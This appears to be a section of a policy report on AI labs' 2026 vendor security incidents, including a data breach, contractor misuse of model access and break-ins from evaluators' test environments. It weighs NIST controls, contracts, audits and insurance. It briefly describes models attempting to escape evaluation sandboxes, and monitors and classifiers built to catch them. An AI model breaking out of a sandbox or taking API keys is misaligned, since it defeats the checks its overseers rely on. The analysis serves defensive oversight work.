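The table matches the year's three main vendor incidents with NIST controls that covered them. The last column is a judgement based on the public facts, not the finding of any investigation.

| Incident | Control | What it would have required | Judgement: would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor breach | Software integrity (SI-7) | Check that software is genuine, and run it with limited privileges | Checking alone probably would not have prevented the break-in; limited privileges would probably have reduced the theft |
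| Mercor breach | Notification agreements (SR-8) | Agree in advance how the vendor will report a compromise | Would not have prevented it; could have helped labs replace exposed passwords and addresses sooner |
| Mythos access | Access agreements (PS-6) | Define what each outside worker may use and how, and track that use | Probably prevented it, if the software enforced the limits; probably shortened it otherwise |
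| Irregular's test environments | External services (SA-9) | Set security requirements for the evaluator and keep checking compliance | Probably prevented the break-ins, if the checks included trying the internet connection; very likely shortened them |

Checking where LiteLLM came from would not have caught the altered versions, because they came from the official site, and a signature or checksum from there could have looked normal. A simpler precaution would have been to wait a day before installing any new version, since the altered ones were online for only 40 minutes. Boyens and colleagues also suggest keeping a list of the components in each piece of software, which would have helped Mercor find the affected computers quickly but would not have kept the malware out.

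The EU chapter's six-monthly check of who has access would have been far too slow for the Mythos incident, which lasted weeks. In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), security specialist Summer Fowler recommended better measures: separating vendors' systems from one another, issuing logins that expire quickly, and recording which model each person uses and why. Short-lived logins would have helped less if the contractors could have used the same flaw to get a new key whenever the old one expired. Fowler's colleague Jake Williams thought Anthropic's failure to notice the intruders was hard to reconcile with its warnings about the model.

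Written requirements alone might not have prevented the Irregular incidents. Because the two companies misunderstood each other, Anthropic could have required a sealed network, received a signed assurance that it was sealed, and still had an open connection. NIST's control on external services would have helped only if someone had tested the network, but it lets the customer decide how to monitor compliance. The EU chapter's requirement for sandboxes has the same weakness, since both companies thought they already had a sandbox.

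### What the standards leave out

Security standards protect information from people who should not see or change it. A vendor that rewrites a safety rule, or gives workers too little time to apply it, has not attacked anyone, so it can still comply with every control above. The closest controls, such as the EU chapter's checks on training data, address tampering. They might catch a worker who deliberately reverses labels, but not 500 workers who carefully apply the wrong rule. A vendor could add processing integrity to its SOC 2 report, but an accountant would probably test whether two people had reviewed each label, rather than whether either understood what the lab intended.

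The standards also do little for a worker who wants to report danger, and they could make reporting harder. Insider-threat programmes look for people who copy confidential files or send them outside the company. A red-teamer who saves a conversation about chemical weapons to show a regulator is doing what these programmes look for, and NIST's guidance does not require the customer to make an exception for her. A lab could keep the protection and still let her report by letting her flag the conversation inside its own system. A regulator could then ask for it without her copying anything.

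The EU chapter mentions retaliation against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities, but only in its examples of a healthy risk culture. The chapter's chairs saw gaps in the law and, in a statement reprinted in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, asked the EU's AI Office for a dedicated whistleblower channel, which now exists. Anthropic promises to protect "staff" who report breaches of its scaling policy and not to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. It does not extend either promise to vendors' workers.

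The general standards cover subcontractors several steps away from the lab, but are hard to apply to them. NIST's control on supplier inventories requires, at a minimum, a list of the companies that the customer pays directly. If a lab has five vendors, each vendor uses four recruiters or subcontractors, and each of those uses three local agencies, the chain contains 85 companies and the lab needs to list only five. Boyens and colleagues recommend research on suppliers further down, and expect each company to impose the requirements on the next. But the chain ends with a freelancer on a laptop, who cannot run her own security programme. Unless the lab or the vendor provides a secure workspace, the requirements will not reach the person who reads the files.

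### Can contracts, audits and insurance fill the gaps?

Defenders of outsourcing can reply that a lab need not wait for a better standard, because it can write whatever it needs into the contract. It could require a vendor to report every rule it adds, keep each version of the guidelines, and test workers on difficult cases after each change. It could also forbid subcontracting without approval and require the vendor to report any breach within hours. Labs are in a strong position to insist on such terms, since a few customers often account for most of a vendor's business. Security requirements also carry little risk of making the lab a joint employer.

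A contract between the lab and the vendor is a good way to address security and the accuracy of instructions, because the lab gains from enforcing those terms. It is less effective at protecting workers who report danger, since the lab may be the company those workers want to report. A worker who is not a party to the contract usually cannot enforce it, though the lab and vendor could include a term that gives workers that right.

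The clothing industry offers a precedent. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, many brands signed a binding agreement with unions on safety in their suppliers' factories. The agreement provided for independent inspections and let the unions take brands to arbitration. In 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle such a case. This enforcement required a third party that could bring claims, in addition to the contracts between brands and suppliers. An AI equivalent would need a union or an independent safety body in that role.

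Audit rights help only if somebody uses them well. Suppose a vendor has failed to screen 2% of its 10,000 workers, and an auditor examines 40 files chosen at random. There is about a 45% chance that the sample will include none of the unscreened workers. Checking every worker against the screening company's records would be much more reliable, but it would give the auditor more personal data. An auditor also cannot easily inspect thousands of homes, and a review of paperwork would not detect a rented account.

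Insurance can pay for investigations, lawsuits and notifying victims. An insurer can also refuse to cover a vendor that lacks basic protections, which gives the vendor a reason to adopt them. But cyber policies commonly exclude the value of lost trade secrets, which may be the lab's main loss, and a payout does not correct a model that has learned the wrong rule. A vendor that serves several labs also has to divide its cover among them. With a $20 million limit and four labs as customers, the labs could recover at most $5 million each on average, and less if the policy also paid workers' claims.

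Contracts could therefore cover most of what the standards omit. Labs rarely publish them, but the weak screening at Anthropic's vendors suggests that Anthropic, at least, was not enforcing strict terms on the people who graded its models.

### What labs changed in 2026

Anthropic has published the most. It dealt with the gap in its grading platforms in April. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also contained the misuse of the API key within 90 minutes of learning of it and fixed the flaw the same day. This is good evidence that Anthropic can respond quickly, but not that it can detect such misuse, because the route had been open for several weeks and the warning came from outside.

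Anthropic's August rules for evaluators are more detailed than any of the standards above. Besides the sealed sandboxes and live monitoring, Anthropic wants evaluators to keep API keys outside the test environment so the model cannot take them. It also built a classifier for its own tests that blocks escape attempts before they run. Anthropic plans similar practices for partners that use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. The August rules do not apply to labelling vendors, and the post announcing them included no new screening requirements for those vendors' workers.

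Other companies have disclosed less. OpenAI has promised to review its terms for outside tests, and Irregular has reportedly taken its tests offline for now. Meta's break with Mercor protects Meta's files from another breach there, but other labs can't learn from it which controls to demand.

It is too early to tell whether these changes work. Anthropic resumed outside cyber evaluations by the end of August, but it has apparently not published how many runs have taken place since then or how often a monitor has stopped one. Anthropic found six bad runs in its July search, or about one in every 23,500. At that rate, the next 70,000 runs would still have a 5% chance of including no break-ins, so evaluators would need at least that many clean runs to be reasonably confident that the new rules had reduced the rate. They would probably need more, because four of the six bad runs came from the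 same faulty scenario and were not independent.

Deliberate tests would produce evidence faster. An evaluator could leave a harmless connection open and time how long the monitor takes to notice it. A lab could have someone with a false CV apply for a vendor's red-teaming job, or authorize a contractor to try to reach a restricted model. The EU chapter recommends frequent red-teaming of networks and periodic tests of personnel integrity, though it does not specify that these should include vendors.

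Outsiders also need to see the results. The office of Rep. Casar of Texas complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether anyone had warned it of such an incident, or whether it could confirm that the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones. Anthropic reported a fourth in September. Its scaling policy calls for outsiders to review roughly once a year whether the company has followed its own main procedures, but not whether those procedures work.
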